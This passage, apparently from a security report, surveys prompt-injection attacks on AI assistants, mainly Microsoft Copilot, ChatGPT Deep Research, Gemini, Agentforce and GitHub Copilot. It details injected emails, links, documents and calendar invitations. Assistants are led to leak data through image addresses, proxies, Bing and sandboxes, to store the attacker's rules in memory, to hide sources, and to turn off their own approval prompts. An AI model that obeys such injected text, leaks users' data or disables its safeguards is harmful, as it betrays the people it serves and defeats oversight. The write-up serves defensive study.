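Ravia prints the allowlist, which had nearly thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. His team searched it for a service that would fetch an outside address from its own servers. A page that redirected the browser or ran a script in it would not work, because the browser was requesting an image. The first suitable function they found was in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites. It fetched outside content to embed in a page. This completed the chain, but only if the victim had connected to her SharePoint account and accepted an invitation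 to the attacker's site.

Teams, Microsoft's chat program, had no such condition. When someone posts a link in Teams, the program shows a preview, and a Microsoft employee quoted by SC Media explained that a proxy service retrieves and caches the external images for it. The proxy would fetch an address the attacker chose, so the victim's browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address. Without Teams, the attacker would have needed a click on a link or an accepted invitation to a SharePoint site.

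The content security policy worked as Microsoft designed it, since the browser contacted only a permitted address. The policy does not control where a permitted service then sends its own requests. The Teams proxy was open to server-side request forgery. That would be a modest flaw in a service that only fetches preview pictures, but it became serious because Copilot's policy allowed requests to Teams.

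The email also contained an instruction never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. This helped conceal the theft, because Copilot left the email out of its list of sources. Reddy and Gujral write that the result looked to the employee like a broken link or image. The data would have been stolen without this instruction too, but the employee might have noticed a stranger's message among the sources.

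Aim Security reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Fortune broke the story on 11 June in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim Security had given Fortune the story in advance. Reddy and Gujral say the changes strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. They add, on less certain authority, that the patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

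### SearchLeak: a prompt inside a hyperlink

A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a chain that needed neither an injected email nor a reference-style image. Taler, who works for the data security company Varonis, targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a firm's mail, meetings and files. The flaw is CVE-2026-42824.

The search page's URL can include a query as a parameter, a value added to the end of the address. Copilot treated this value as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened, so an attacker could put a prompt in a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, tools that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to block it.

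This makes the early part of the chain quite different from EchoLeak's, where the instructions arrived inside a document and had to pass for office correspondence. SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the place meant for the employee's own question, and the prompt that Taler prints is undisguised. It tells Copilot to find an email, take its title and put the title in an image address. Because the prompt ordered the search, the attacker did not have to wait for the employee to ask a relevant question, but he did need a click. Taler notes that without the parameter, the attacker could not have put his own image into the answer.

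Microsoft also had a protection against dangerous output here. It wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block so that the browser would display any HTML in it as plain text. But Copilot shows an answer while still writing it, and Microsoft applied the wrapping only once the answer was complete. Before then, the browser briefly treated the image as real and sent a request for it. This is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. EchoLeak got past a filter that failed to recognise a notation, whereas this filter would have neutralised the image if it had run a moment earlier.

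The request still had to satisfy the content security policy, which allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature accepts the address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch and analyse. The attacker's image address pointed to this feature and contained a second address, on the attacker's own server, that included the email's title. When Bing fetched the second address, the attacker's server received the title. The policy would have blocked a direct request to that server, just as it blocked EchoLeak's image before the researchers found a route through SharePoint and Teams.

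Taler shows in detail only the theft of a single email subject line. That can be enough to take over an account, since services often put one-time login codes there. An attacker could request a code for the victim's account and read it when it arrived. Taler also says the chain could reach calendars, SharePoint documents and stored files. This is plausible, because Copilot searches with the user's permissions, but his worked example does not demonstrate it.

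Varonis had already used a prompt in a URL parameter against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack it called Reprompt. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise product. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch, another Varonis chain against Microsoft's Copilot, also began with a prompt in a URL.

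Taler states that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a maximum severity rating of critical. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives the rating as "10/10 critical", but the number is probably a mistranslation of the label, because Microsoft rates severity in words on its own scale, separate from CVSS.

### ChatMate: out through the code sandbox

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through the browser, but ChatMate, an attack by researchers at the data security company Rubrik, did not use it. Copilot can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment supposed to isolate them from everything else. Ori Lahav of Rubrik presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 and again to journalists in Tokyo in November. The details that follow come from a Japanese report of the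 Tokyo briefing, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

The victim uploads an ordinary-looking document to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document direct Copilot to break out of the sandbox through a path traversal, a flaw that lets a program reach files outside the directory it should be confined to. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, was in the container runtime of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The runtime starts isolated programs and keeps them apart. Microsoft had built the sandbox without an internet connection, but the machine running it, a Kubernetes node, had one.

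Each part would have been of little use without the others. The hidden instructions alone could have made Copilot run a program, but that program could not have contacted the attacker. The attacker could not have used the path traversal alone, since an outsider cannot normally run programs in someone else's Copilot. If the node had also been offline, the program could not have contacted the attacker even after escaping.

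Once out, the attacker had a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot, unlike in the other chains, where he has to decide beforehand what to ask for and then receives whatever the model selects. In Rubrik's demonstration, which lasts about 35 seconds, the attacker types requests on his own screen, such as one for every document that contains passwords, and the victim's Copilot answers them. The victim sees only a harmless reply about the document she uploaded. Rubrik calls this "remote prompt execution".

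ChatMate is a one-click attack in the sense used here, because the victim has to give Copilot a file that the attacker supplied. This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since people upload documents to an assistant because they have not read them, and the usual warnings about attachments concern opening a file on one's own computer.

Lahav said that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as any older containment environment, and that this one failed because it exposed more to attack than its purpose required. The path traversal is a conventional bug that Microsoft could repair completely. Rubrik reported it in February 2026. Microsoft finished the repair on its servers in April and paid the researchers $48,000.

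### ReLeak: three exit routes from one email

The researchers who found EchoLeak returned to Copilot in the summer of 2026. By then they worked for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click chains, which the team had found with AI agents that wrote and tested malicious prompts.

All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while handling an ordinary request. Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the email. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's explanation that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Copilot then sent the data out without asking the employee for approval.

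In the first exit route, Copilot put confidential data in an image address, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server by fetching the image, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRadar says Teams relayed the data, but the other reports agree that it was Bing.

Another route used Copilot's ability to create documents and save them to the user's online storage. The email made it save a document containing an address with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background processes then examined the new file and visited the address. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. It also worked after the conversation had ended, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes, so closing Copilot at once would not have stopped it. In Cato's tests, the requests reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes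 later without anyone opening the file, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*. A content security policy doesn't prevent this because no browser is involved.

The remaining route was the code sandbox, where the email had Copilot run a short Python program that sent the data straight to the attacker's server. Punto Informatico reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

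Each route worked by itself. An attacker could also have combined them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three together. Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, but the file route stayed open until 11 November and the Bing route until 15 November, so an attacker with a spare exit route could have kept using it after the first repair.

The flaw in each of the three exit routes has its own CVE: CVE-2026-124115 for Bing, CVE-2026-124132 for the saved files and CVE-2026-78501 for the sandbox. The injection that starts all three has no CVE of its own. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on ReLeak, only the sandbox flaw had a public record, with a CVSS score of 8.6, which is rated High. But *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical.

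### What the repairs changed

The table compares the six chains. Cato reported each ReLeak flaw at some point between 29 July and 20 August 2026.

| Chain | Entry | Protection passed | Exit route | Trigger | Score | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Classifier, link redaction, CSP | Image fetched by Teams | Routine question | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) | January 2025 | May 2025 |
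| SearchLeak | Prompt in a hyperlink | Wrapping of output, CSP | Image fetched by Bing | Click on the link | Critical (Microsoft's label) | No date given | June 2026 |
| ChatMate | Document | Code sandbox | Node with internet access | Upload of the file | 8.8 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Classifier, CSP | Image fetched by Bing | Routine request | Not public in early December 2026 | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
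| ReLeak, saved files | Email | Classifier | Background processing of files | Routine request | Not public in early December 2026 | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Classifier, network block | Direct request from the sandbox | Routine request | 8.6 | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Researchers had to replace the exit route more often than any other part of the chain. After Microsoft dealt with EchoLeak, the next chains sent data out through Bing and through the machine under the sandbox. Bing was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. SearchLeak used it, and Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, but within about two months Cato was reporting another way to send data through Bing. Microsoft also fixed the sandbox's path traversal in April, and by 20 August Cato had reported that a program in the sandbox could reach the internet.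 The accounts of ReLeak do not describe the faulty functions in enough detail to show whether Cato found new bugs or remnants of the old ones. Either way, the fixes appear to have closed particular holes in Bing and the sandbox without securing either against being used to send data out.

Most of these exits work the same way. SharePoint, Teams, Bing and the background file processor all fetch addresses on someone's behalf from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's rules do not apply. They do this for sensible reasons, such as showing a preview or analysing a picture. Taler recommends that security teams review their allowlists and treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way out. Microsoft could have reviewed its own list this way after EchoLeak, and would have identified Bing's image search.

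Every chain kept the same middle step, in which Copilot followed instructions that its user had not written while it had that user's access to the firm's data. The emails' disguise hardly changed either. EchoLeak's email passed as a request to a colleague in January 2025, and ReLeak's passed as a business requirement in the summer of 2026. SearchLeak delivered the instructions through a hyperlink and ChatMate through an uploaded file, so neither was zero-click. Cato then showed that the email route was still open.

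Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI applications and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the table gives it some support. Copilot did reject Cato's direct instruction, but that is weak evidence of progress, since a blunt message would also have failed in 2025. A better objection is that a list of published attacks contains only successes. The researchers do not say how many attempts failed, and a team with AI agents can make many. The table would look the same even if passing the classifier had become ten times harder between the two attacks. The series shows that Microsoft had not closed off the first step by the summer of 2026, but not how often that step works.

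The repairs did not become uniformly faster either. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about two to fix ChatMate. The sandbox flaw in ReLeak took four to seven weeks, depending on when in the reporting window Cato sent it, and the Bing flaw took twelve to sixteen. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak on its own servers, and customers could do little to protect themselves in the meantime. Microsoft normally keeps such flaws confidential until it has fixed them, so a firm that used Copilot in October 2026 would not have known about two ways that attackers could still take data from its mailboxes.

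No attacker is known to have used any of these chains in the wild. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. The assurance for ReLeak is weaker, because it comes from Cato, which said only that it was not aware of affected customers. Faisal's article credits that statement to Microsoft in the line below the headline and to Cato in the text. Researchers outside Microsoft have almost no way to check, because a victim sees a broken image or a normal answer and her browser contacts only Microsoft. The requests to the attacker's server come from Teams, Bing or a background process, so if anyone has a record of them, Microsoft does.

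## Case reports from other assistants that read mail, calendars and web pages

The Copilot chains depended on Microsoft services such as the Teams proxy and Bing's image search. Researchers have also attacked assistants from OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and Perplexity, whose different features create different weak points. In each case the assistant followed instructions that an outsider had written. The cases differ mainly in how the attacker got the stolen data out, and in some the attacker gained something other than data.

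### ShadowLeak: out through OpenAI's servers

In February 2025 OpenAI added an agent called Deep Research to ChatGPT. It spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. A user can connect it to Gmail as well as the web. With both connections, it meets all three of Willison's conditions. ShadowLeak, an attack developed by the security firm Radware, required only these conditions.

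The attacker sends an email that appears to concern a company restructuring. It contains instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and look them up on a compliance website, which is really the attacker's server. He can hide these instructions in white text on a white background. The attack starts when the victim asks Deep Research for a report that draws on her mail. In Radware's example she asks about all of the day's emails, so the attacker doesn't need the long, repetitive message that EchoLeak used to match many questions. The agent reads his email with the rest and sends the employee's details to his server by including them in the web address it opens. It does this without asking for her approval, and nothing appears on her screen.

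Radware's *ShadowLeak* is more informative than most such reports because it includes the failed attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. The researchers then questioned the agent about its tools and learnt that one of them could open web addresses directly. ChatGPT also displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see where each draft had failed. An email that named the tool sometimes worked. Telling the agent to retry, and blaming the failures on the network, worked more often, but the agent sometimes opened the address without the data. Finally, the researchers told the model to encode the data in Base64, which anyone can reverse, and described this as a security measure. Radware reports that this version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests.

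Radware's explanation is that the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that carries out tool calls, so that software received only a string that looked harmless. This fits the sequence of failures, but the researchers inferred it from outside the system. The 100% success rate is also hard to interpret, because Radware doesn't give the number of tests and the email included instructions for the agent to keep trying until it succeeded, so one success may have come after several refusals.

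EchoLeak sent data out through the victim's browser, where a content security policy restricted it, whereas ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's cloud, so a firm that inspects its employees' web traffic would have seen only an ordinary connection to ChatGPT. ChatGPT showed images only from certain addresses, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The attacker could therefore send data directly to his own server rather than through a trusted service.

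Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for vendors. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. Radware expects the same method to work through other connected services, such as Google Drive and Outlook, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

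### ZombieAgent: a way round the repair

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by letting ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so the assistant could no longer add a stolen name to the end. Radware reported a way round this on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the fix. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT spelt out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order, unchanged.

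The rule failed because a choice among fixed addresses also carries information. If n addresses are equally likely, choosing one of them conveys

log₂ n bits

With 37 addresses (26 letters, 10 digits and a space), each request leaks about 5.2 bits. In principle, two addresses would be enough, at one bit per request. To preserve the order of the characters, the researchers gave each position its own set of addresses, so a block of ten characters takes 360 addresses before counting spaces. OpenAI's rule therefore made the email longer and the theft slower, but did not prevent the theft. Preventing it requires limiting which addresses the agent may open. *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI then restricted the agent from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions.

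ShadowLeak stole data once each time the user had the agent work on her mail. ZombieAgent could also use ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations, to make the theft permanent. OpenAI had anticipated some of this and prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a conversation after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address that it found in memory. But it could still read memory first and use Gmail afterwards.

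This variant is a one-click attack, because the user has to share a file with ChatGPT once. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first is to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user writes anything, and to follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. The web addresses stay in the email, which is apparently how the attack avoided the ban on opening addresses from memory. Once the rules are stored, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers the user, even in a new chat. Radware also had ChatGPT change the medical history it had stored so that it gave harmful medical advice, an attack that works without any way to send data out.

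Another variant of ZombieAgent spreads to the victim's contacts. The email has ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mails the same message to each of them. Radware calls this propagation, but it is closer to conventional bulk mail with a well-chosen list of recipients, because the attacker's server sends the messages. In the Morris II research worm, the assistants themselves passed the prompt on.

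Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, confirming Radware's finding. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that the feature that connects outside services left beta testing in the same month.

### ForcedLeak: a trusted address for five dollars

Like EchoLeak, ForcedLeak used the browser and had to satisfy a content security policy. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a firm's customer records. Many firms that use Salesforce put a Web-to-Lead form on their public websites. A visitor enters their details, and the system files them as a sales lead for an employee to follow up.

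Noma Security, an Israeli firm that sells protection for AI systems, placed its injection in this form's description field, which allowed enough characters for multi-step instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the lead, the agent followed the injected instructions along with her request. It looked up information about her company's leads and wrote it into an image address, which the browser then requested. The attacker hardly has to worry about whether the agent will retrieve the injected text, because the form exists to collect text from strangers and the employee's job is to process it.

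The policy allowed images from a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that the domain could be bought for as little as $5. Whoever owned it would receive the data. Martin's *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025) quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the policy. Like the output code in Hardy's compiler, the allowlist was presumably correct when it was written, but it became unsafe when the registration lapsed, even though nobody had edited the policy.

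The Hacker News gives ForcedLeak a CVSS score of 9.4 and quotes Ravia, who calls it a subset of the techniques in EchoLeak. That description fits most of the chain. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, likewise calls it a classic case of his lethal trifecta. But the data left by a different route, because EchoLeak relied on a permitted service that forwarded the request to the attacker, while in ForcedLeak the attacker could own the permitted domain. A routine check of domain registrations would have found this without testing the model.

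Noma reported the chain on 28 July 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, and from 8 September it allowed its agents to send output only to addresses on a trusted list. It also regained control of the expired domain. Salesforce confirmed the flaw and the patches but declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw.

### GeminiJack: a shared document

Noma found a shorter chain in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and in the related product Vertex AI Search. The attacker shares a Google document with an employee, or sends her an email or calendar invitation. She doesn't have to open it. When she runs a search to which it seems relevant, the application places it in the context window. Gemini then runs both her search and the attacker's, which might be for all emails from the sales department, and adds the results of the attacker's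 search to the address of an image on his server.

SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes the browser sending the request straight to the attacker's domain and mentions no policy that Noma had to bypass. If that account is complete, the chain needed neither a forwarding service nor an expired domain. A shared document also has an advantage over an email for the attacker, who can presumably edit it after sharing it.

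Google received the report in June 2025 and had resolved the flaw by November. Paganini (2025) reported the repair in December in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. It is unclear how much the repair fixed. Noma's blog post said that it "addresses the core issue" of confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what had changed. Noma could check that its own attack no longer worked, but that doesn't establish that Gemini can now keep instructions and content apart. David C's argument about tokens gives a reason to doubt that it can. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's description of the flaw as "an architectural weakness", and one repair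 seldom removes a weakness of that kind.

### Calendar invitations that operate a house

An injected instruction can also make an assistant control physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations that led Google's Gemini to open the windows of an apartment, switch on its boiler and control its lights.

The attacker needs the victim's email address and has to get an invitation onto her calendar. He writes his instructions in the event's title. Google lets users hide invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expect most people to keep the default setting. The attack begins when the victim asks Gemini what is on her calendar this week.

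Gemini uses a central model, called the orchestrator, to plan a task and call specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls household devices. To limit what a compromised agent could do, Google allowed only the orchestrator to start other agents, and each agent shared its output but kept the rest of its context private. These limits did not stop the attack, because the attacker's instructions were in the title of an event, which the calendar agent had to include in its output when the user asked to see her events. The orchestrator therefore received the instructions to wait until the user said "thank you" or something similar and then call the Google Home agent. When she thanked Gemini, the windows opened.

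On Android phones, Gemini can also open other applications. The researchers had it start Zoom and stream the victim's video to the attacker. They also had it open a web page whose server could estimate her location from her phone's IP address. They used two invitations to steal the titles of six meetings. One made Gemini write a web address that contained the titles, and the other made it open that address when she said thanks.

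Nassi and colleagues call this "1/2-click" activation. The victim has to ask the assistant about her calendar or mail, but most people check these several times a day. EchoLeak also relied on the victim making a routine request unrelated to the attack.

### How the researchers rated the danger

The paper lists fourteen outcomes and rates the risk of each with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the security of cars. The impact of an outcome is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six factors, each with a value from 0 to 3:

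L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Higher values mean an easier attack. The researchers say a typical invitation attack needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2) and no special timing (3). The attacker must know the victim's email address (2), can prepare in less than a day (3) and relies on something the user does often (2). The average is 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A table of impact against likelihood then gives the risk.

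| Outcome | Risk without defences | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

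The paper rates 73% of the threats high to critical, but its own list gives ten of fourteen, or 71%. It also describes all fourteen as demonstrated, but the text presents phishing and the worm as extensions of other attacks and relies on somebody else's earlier demonstration for disinformation.

A larger problem is that the likelihood score averages six factors, so a requirement the attacker cannot meet lowers the score by at most half a point, whereas in an attack graph it would reduce the chance of success to zero. An attack with five factors at 3 and the sixth at 0 still scores 2.5, or "very likely". None of the factors measures how often the model follows the attacker's instructions. The score is better read as a measure of how easy an attack is to attempt, and the researchers make a good case that it is easy, since they needed only an invitation and an ordinary computer.

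The right-hand column is an estimate too. The researchers proposed a combination of defences, such as asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data and comparing the model's behaviour with and without that data. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. That assumption lowers the average to 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". They did not test the combination against an attacker who tried to bypass it.

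Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that it asked them to include, Google acknowledged the research and said it had made the repairs a high priority. It had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. Google also described the techniques as "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' video recordings of attacks on its working products.

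### The calendar as an exit route

*Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, by the application security company Miggo, describes an attack that Google's stricter treatment of web addresses would not have affected, because the data never left through a web address. Miggo put its instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. They had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule, such as whether she was free on Saturday. Gemini then summarised her meetings for that day, including private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new calendar event. It told her only that the time was free.

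According to Miggo, the attacker could read the new event in many companies' calendar set-ups without needing a server of his own. The report doesn't specify the set-ups, so it is unclear whether any outsider could have read the event or only someone with access to the victim's calendar, such as a colleague. If only such people could read it, the breach of privacy would still be serious, but much smaller than EchoLeak.

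Google was already using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. Miggo thinks its text got past that model because nothing in it looked dangerous. A user might well ask for a summary of her meetings or a new calendar entry. The request was harmful because of who had written it and who could read the result, which a filter can't easily detect from the words alone.

Dataconomy's *Miggo Security Bypasses Google Gemini Defenses via Calendar Invites* (2026) presents this attack as a defeat for Google's defences. Miggo used plain English, which counts against the assumption by Nassi and colleagues that an attacker would need special hardware and months of work. But Google may not have adopted all the defences they proposed. Miggo also gives no date for its test. Its prompt asked about Saturday 19 July, a date that falls in 2025, so the attack may be several months older than its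 publication in January 2026. Miggo writes that Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw.

### Browser agents and unattended agents

An agent built into a browser may be able to read files on the user's computer, which a web page normally cannot do, and it can also use the accounts the user is logged in to. On 3 March 2026, Zenity Labs (2026) announced PleaseFix, a group of flaws in browsers with built-in agents. The examples it published concern Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity.

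Here too, the attacker sends a calendar invitation containing instructions. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent treats the instructions as part of that task. It opens files on the user's disk through the browser and sends their contents to the attacker. The whole attack takes less than a minute, according to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*. Comet produced internal safety warnings, but by then the data had left. The warnings would have helped only if the browser had stopped the agent as soon as one appeared.

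The other published attack reached 1Password, a password manager. The Decoder explains that the agent worked in a browser where the user had already unlocked her vault, and that the attacker could take over the entire account. The attacker did not need to break the vault's encryption because the agent could open it as the user would. Stealing a vault can expose more than stealing a single file because the vault holds the passwords to the user's other accounts.

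Zenity calls PleaseFix zero-click. That label is more doubtful than it is for EchoLeak, because the user directs the agent to the attacker's invitation, much as Rehberger's user brought Bing Chat to a hostile page. Still, the user has no reason to suspect an ordinary meeting request and never sees the agent open her files. Zenity Labs, which sells protection for agents, writes that Perplexity fixed the file attack before publication. The Decoder adds that Perplexity and 1Password both shipped fixes but that users had to turn some of them on, so the default configuration remained exposed.

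AgentForger, an attack from July 2026, shows that the number of clicks an attack requires may be a poor measure of the damage it can do. A single click by the victim created a new agent, which then ran unattended every five minutes. Unlike the attacks that wait for the victim's next question, AgentForger required nothing more from the victim after that click.

### Where the flaws lay

The table divides the steps in each chain into three kinds. A conventional flaw is one that engineers could find and fix without considering the model's behaviour. A permission working as designed is something the user or her firm wanted the assistant to be able to do.

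| Case | Conventional flaw | Permission working as designed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | No limit on the addresses the agent could open | Reading mail and browsing the web | Followed an email and encoded the data |
| ZombieAgent | A rule that covered changes to addresses but not the choice among them | Reading mail, browsing and using memory | Spelt out the data and stored the attacker's rules |
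| ForcedLeak | An expired domain on the allowlist | Looking up customer records for an employee | Followed text from a public form |
| GeminiJack | Images loaded from the attacker's server | Searching mail, calendars and documents | Followed text in a shared document |
| *Invitation Is All You Need* | None needed to operate the devices | Controlling the home and opening applications | Followed an event's title after a delay |
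| Miggo's calendar attack | None evident | Creating events that others could see | Followed an event's description and concealed the result |
| PleaseFix | Access to local files from the browser | Using accounts and a vault that the user had opened | Followed an invitation and raised warnings too late |

Choosing between the first two columns is partly a matter of judgement, since web pages can normally load images from any address. The expired domain in ForcedLeak is the only entry that would have been a clear mistake on a website without AI.

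The two calendar attacks on Gemini need so few flaws and are the hardest to fix because they use only functions that people want from the assistant. Asking the user to confirm each action would have stopped the windows from opening, but it would also have interrupted the user every time. Confirmation is easier to justify for opening a window than for creating a calendar entry, yet in Miggo's attack creating a calendar entry was enough to expose the data.

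## Case reports of chains that end in code execution

Most of the attacks on mail assistants ended once the assistant had sent private data to the attacker. Attacks on programmers' tools can also let the attacker run his own program on the victim's computer, which security engineers call code execution. ChatMate and one of the ReLeak chains also ran programs, but in a sandbox on Microsoft's servers. On a programmer's own machine, the attacker's program can read her files, use her saved passwords and connect directly to his server, so he no longer needs an image address or a proxy to get the data out.

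Coding agents read a software project, edit its files and run commands to test the result. Much of what they read is public text, such as bug reports, documentation and other people's code. They work on machines that hold credentials for code repositories and cloud services. Because these agents can already run programs, an attacker only has to get the model to use a tool it has, and doesn't need to find a bug in an image library, as the makers of FORCEDENTRY did.

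CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, the coding assistant built into the GitHub website, falls between data theft and code execution. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found it in June 2025. He hid instructions in a pull request, in a kind of comment that GitHub doesn't display. The instructions took effect when a developer with access to private repositories asked Copilot a question (Dataconomy, 2025). The stolen material included cloud access keys and details of unpatched vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. The material left through GitHub's own infrastructure, which the content security policy permitted.

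Mayraz also gained control of Copilot's answers, so he could make it recommend malicious code that the developer might then run. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 and reports that GitHub fixed it by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. That is a cruder fix than any Microsoft made after EchoLeak, and it stops data from leaking through any image. By itself, it would not stop a stranger's hidden comment from influencing Copilot's advice.

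### GitHub Copilot: an agent that changes its own settings

Copilot also works as an agent inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In mid-2025 the agent needed the user's approval to run a command, but not to create or change a file in the project folder. VS Code keeps some of its settings in a file in that folder. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger describes searching the settings for one that would help an attacker. He found an experimental option, present in the ordinary release, that turned off all of the agent's approval requests.

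The attack starts with instructions hidden in something the agent will read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report. When the developer asks Copilot for help with that material, Copilot follows them and adds one line to the settings file, creating the file if it doesn't exist. The setting takes effect immediately and lets Copilot run commands without asking, including the command in the rest of the injected text. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on Windows and macOS by opening the calculator, a standard harmless way to prove that code ran. He also had Copilot download malware that connected the machine to a remote control server.

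Microsoft was right to put its safeguard on running commands, since that is the dangerous act. But the file that controlled the safeguard was unprotected, which made the safeguard ineffective. Tymshare's billing file was exposed in much the same way.

Rehberger also made a version with invisible characters, so that a developer reading the file would see nothing odd. It worked several times but was much less reliable. Models often refused such text, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters. He gives no success rate for either version.

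There is little doubt that the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, was real. Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk also found it, which suggests that it was not hard to find. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, later confirmed that outside text could lead Copilot in VS Code to run an attacker's code. According to the technology news site The Stack, he could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tested.

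MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) records Microsoft's score of 7.8. Microsoft classed the attack as local, meaning that the attacker works through the victim's machine and not across a network. An analyst considering an injection in a web page might well have chosen "network", which would raise the score to 8.8.

The agent could misuse other files besides the settings file. Rehberger told Microsoft about one that defines tasks for the editor to run, and about the list of tools attached to the agent. Many developers also keep two or three different agents in one project folder, so an injected instruction could make one agent loosen another's restrictions. In November 2025 a researcher posting as Ari_MaccariTA said that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had released another, for CVE-2025-64660. Intruder reproduces the post,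 which doesn't explain how he bypassed the fix.

### The Model Context Protocol

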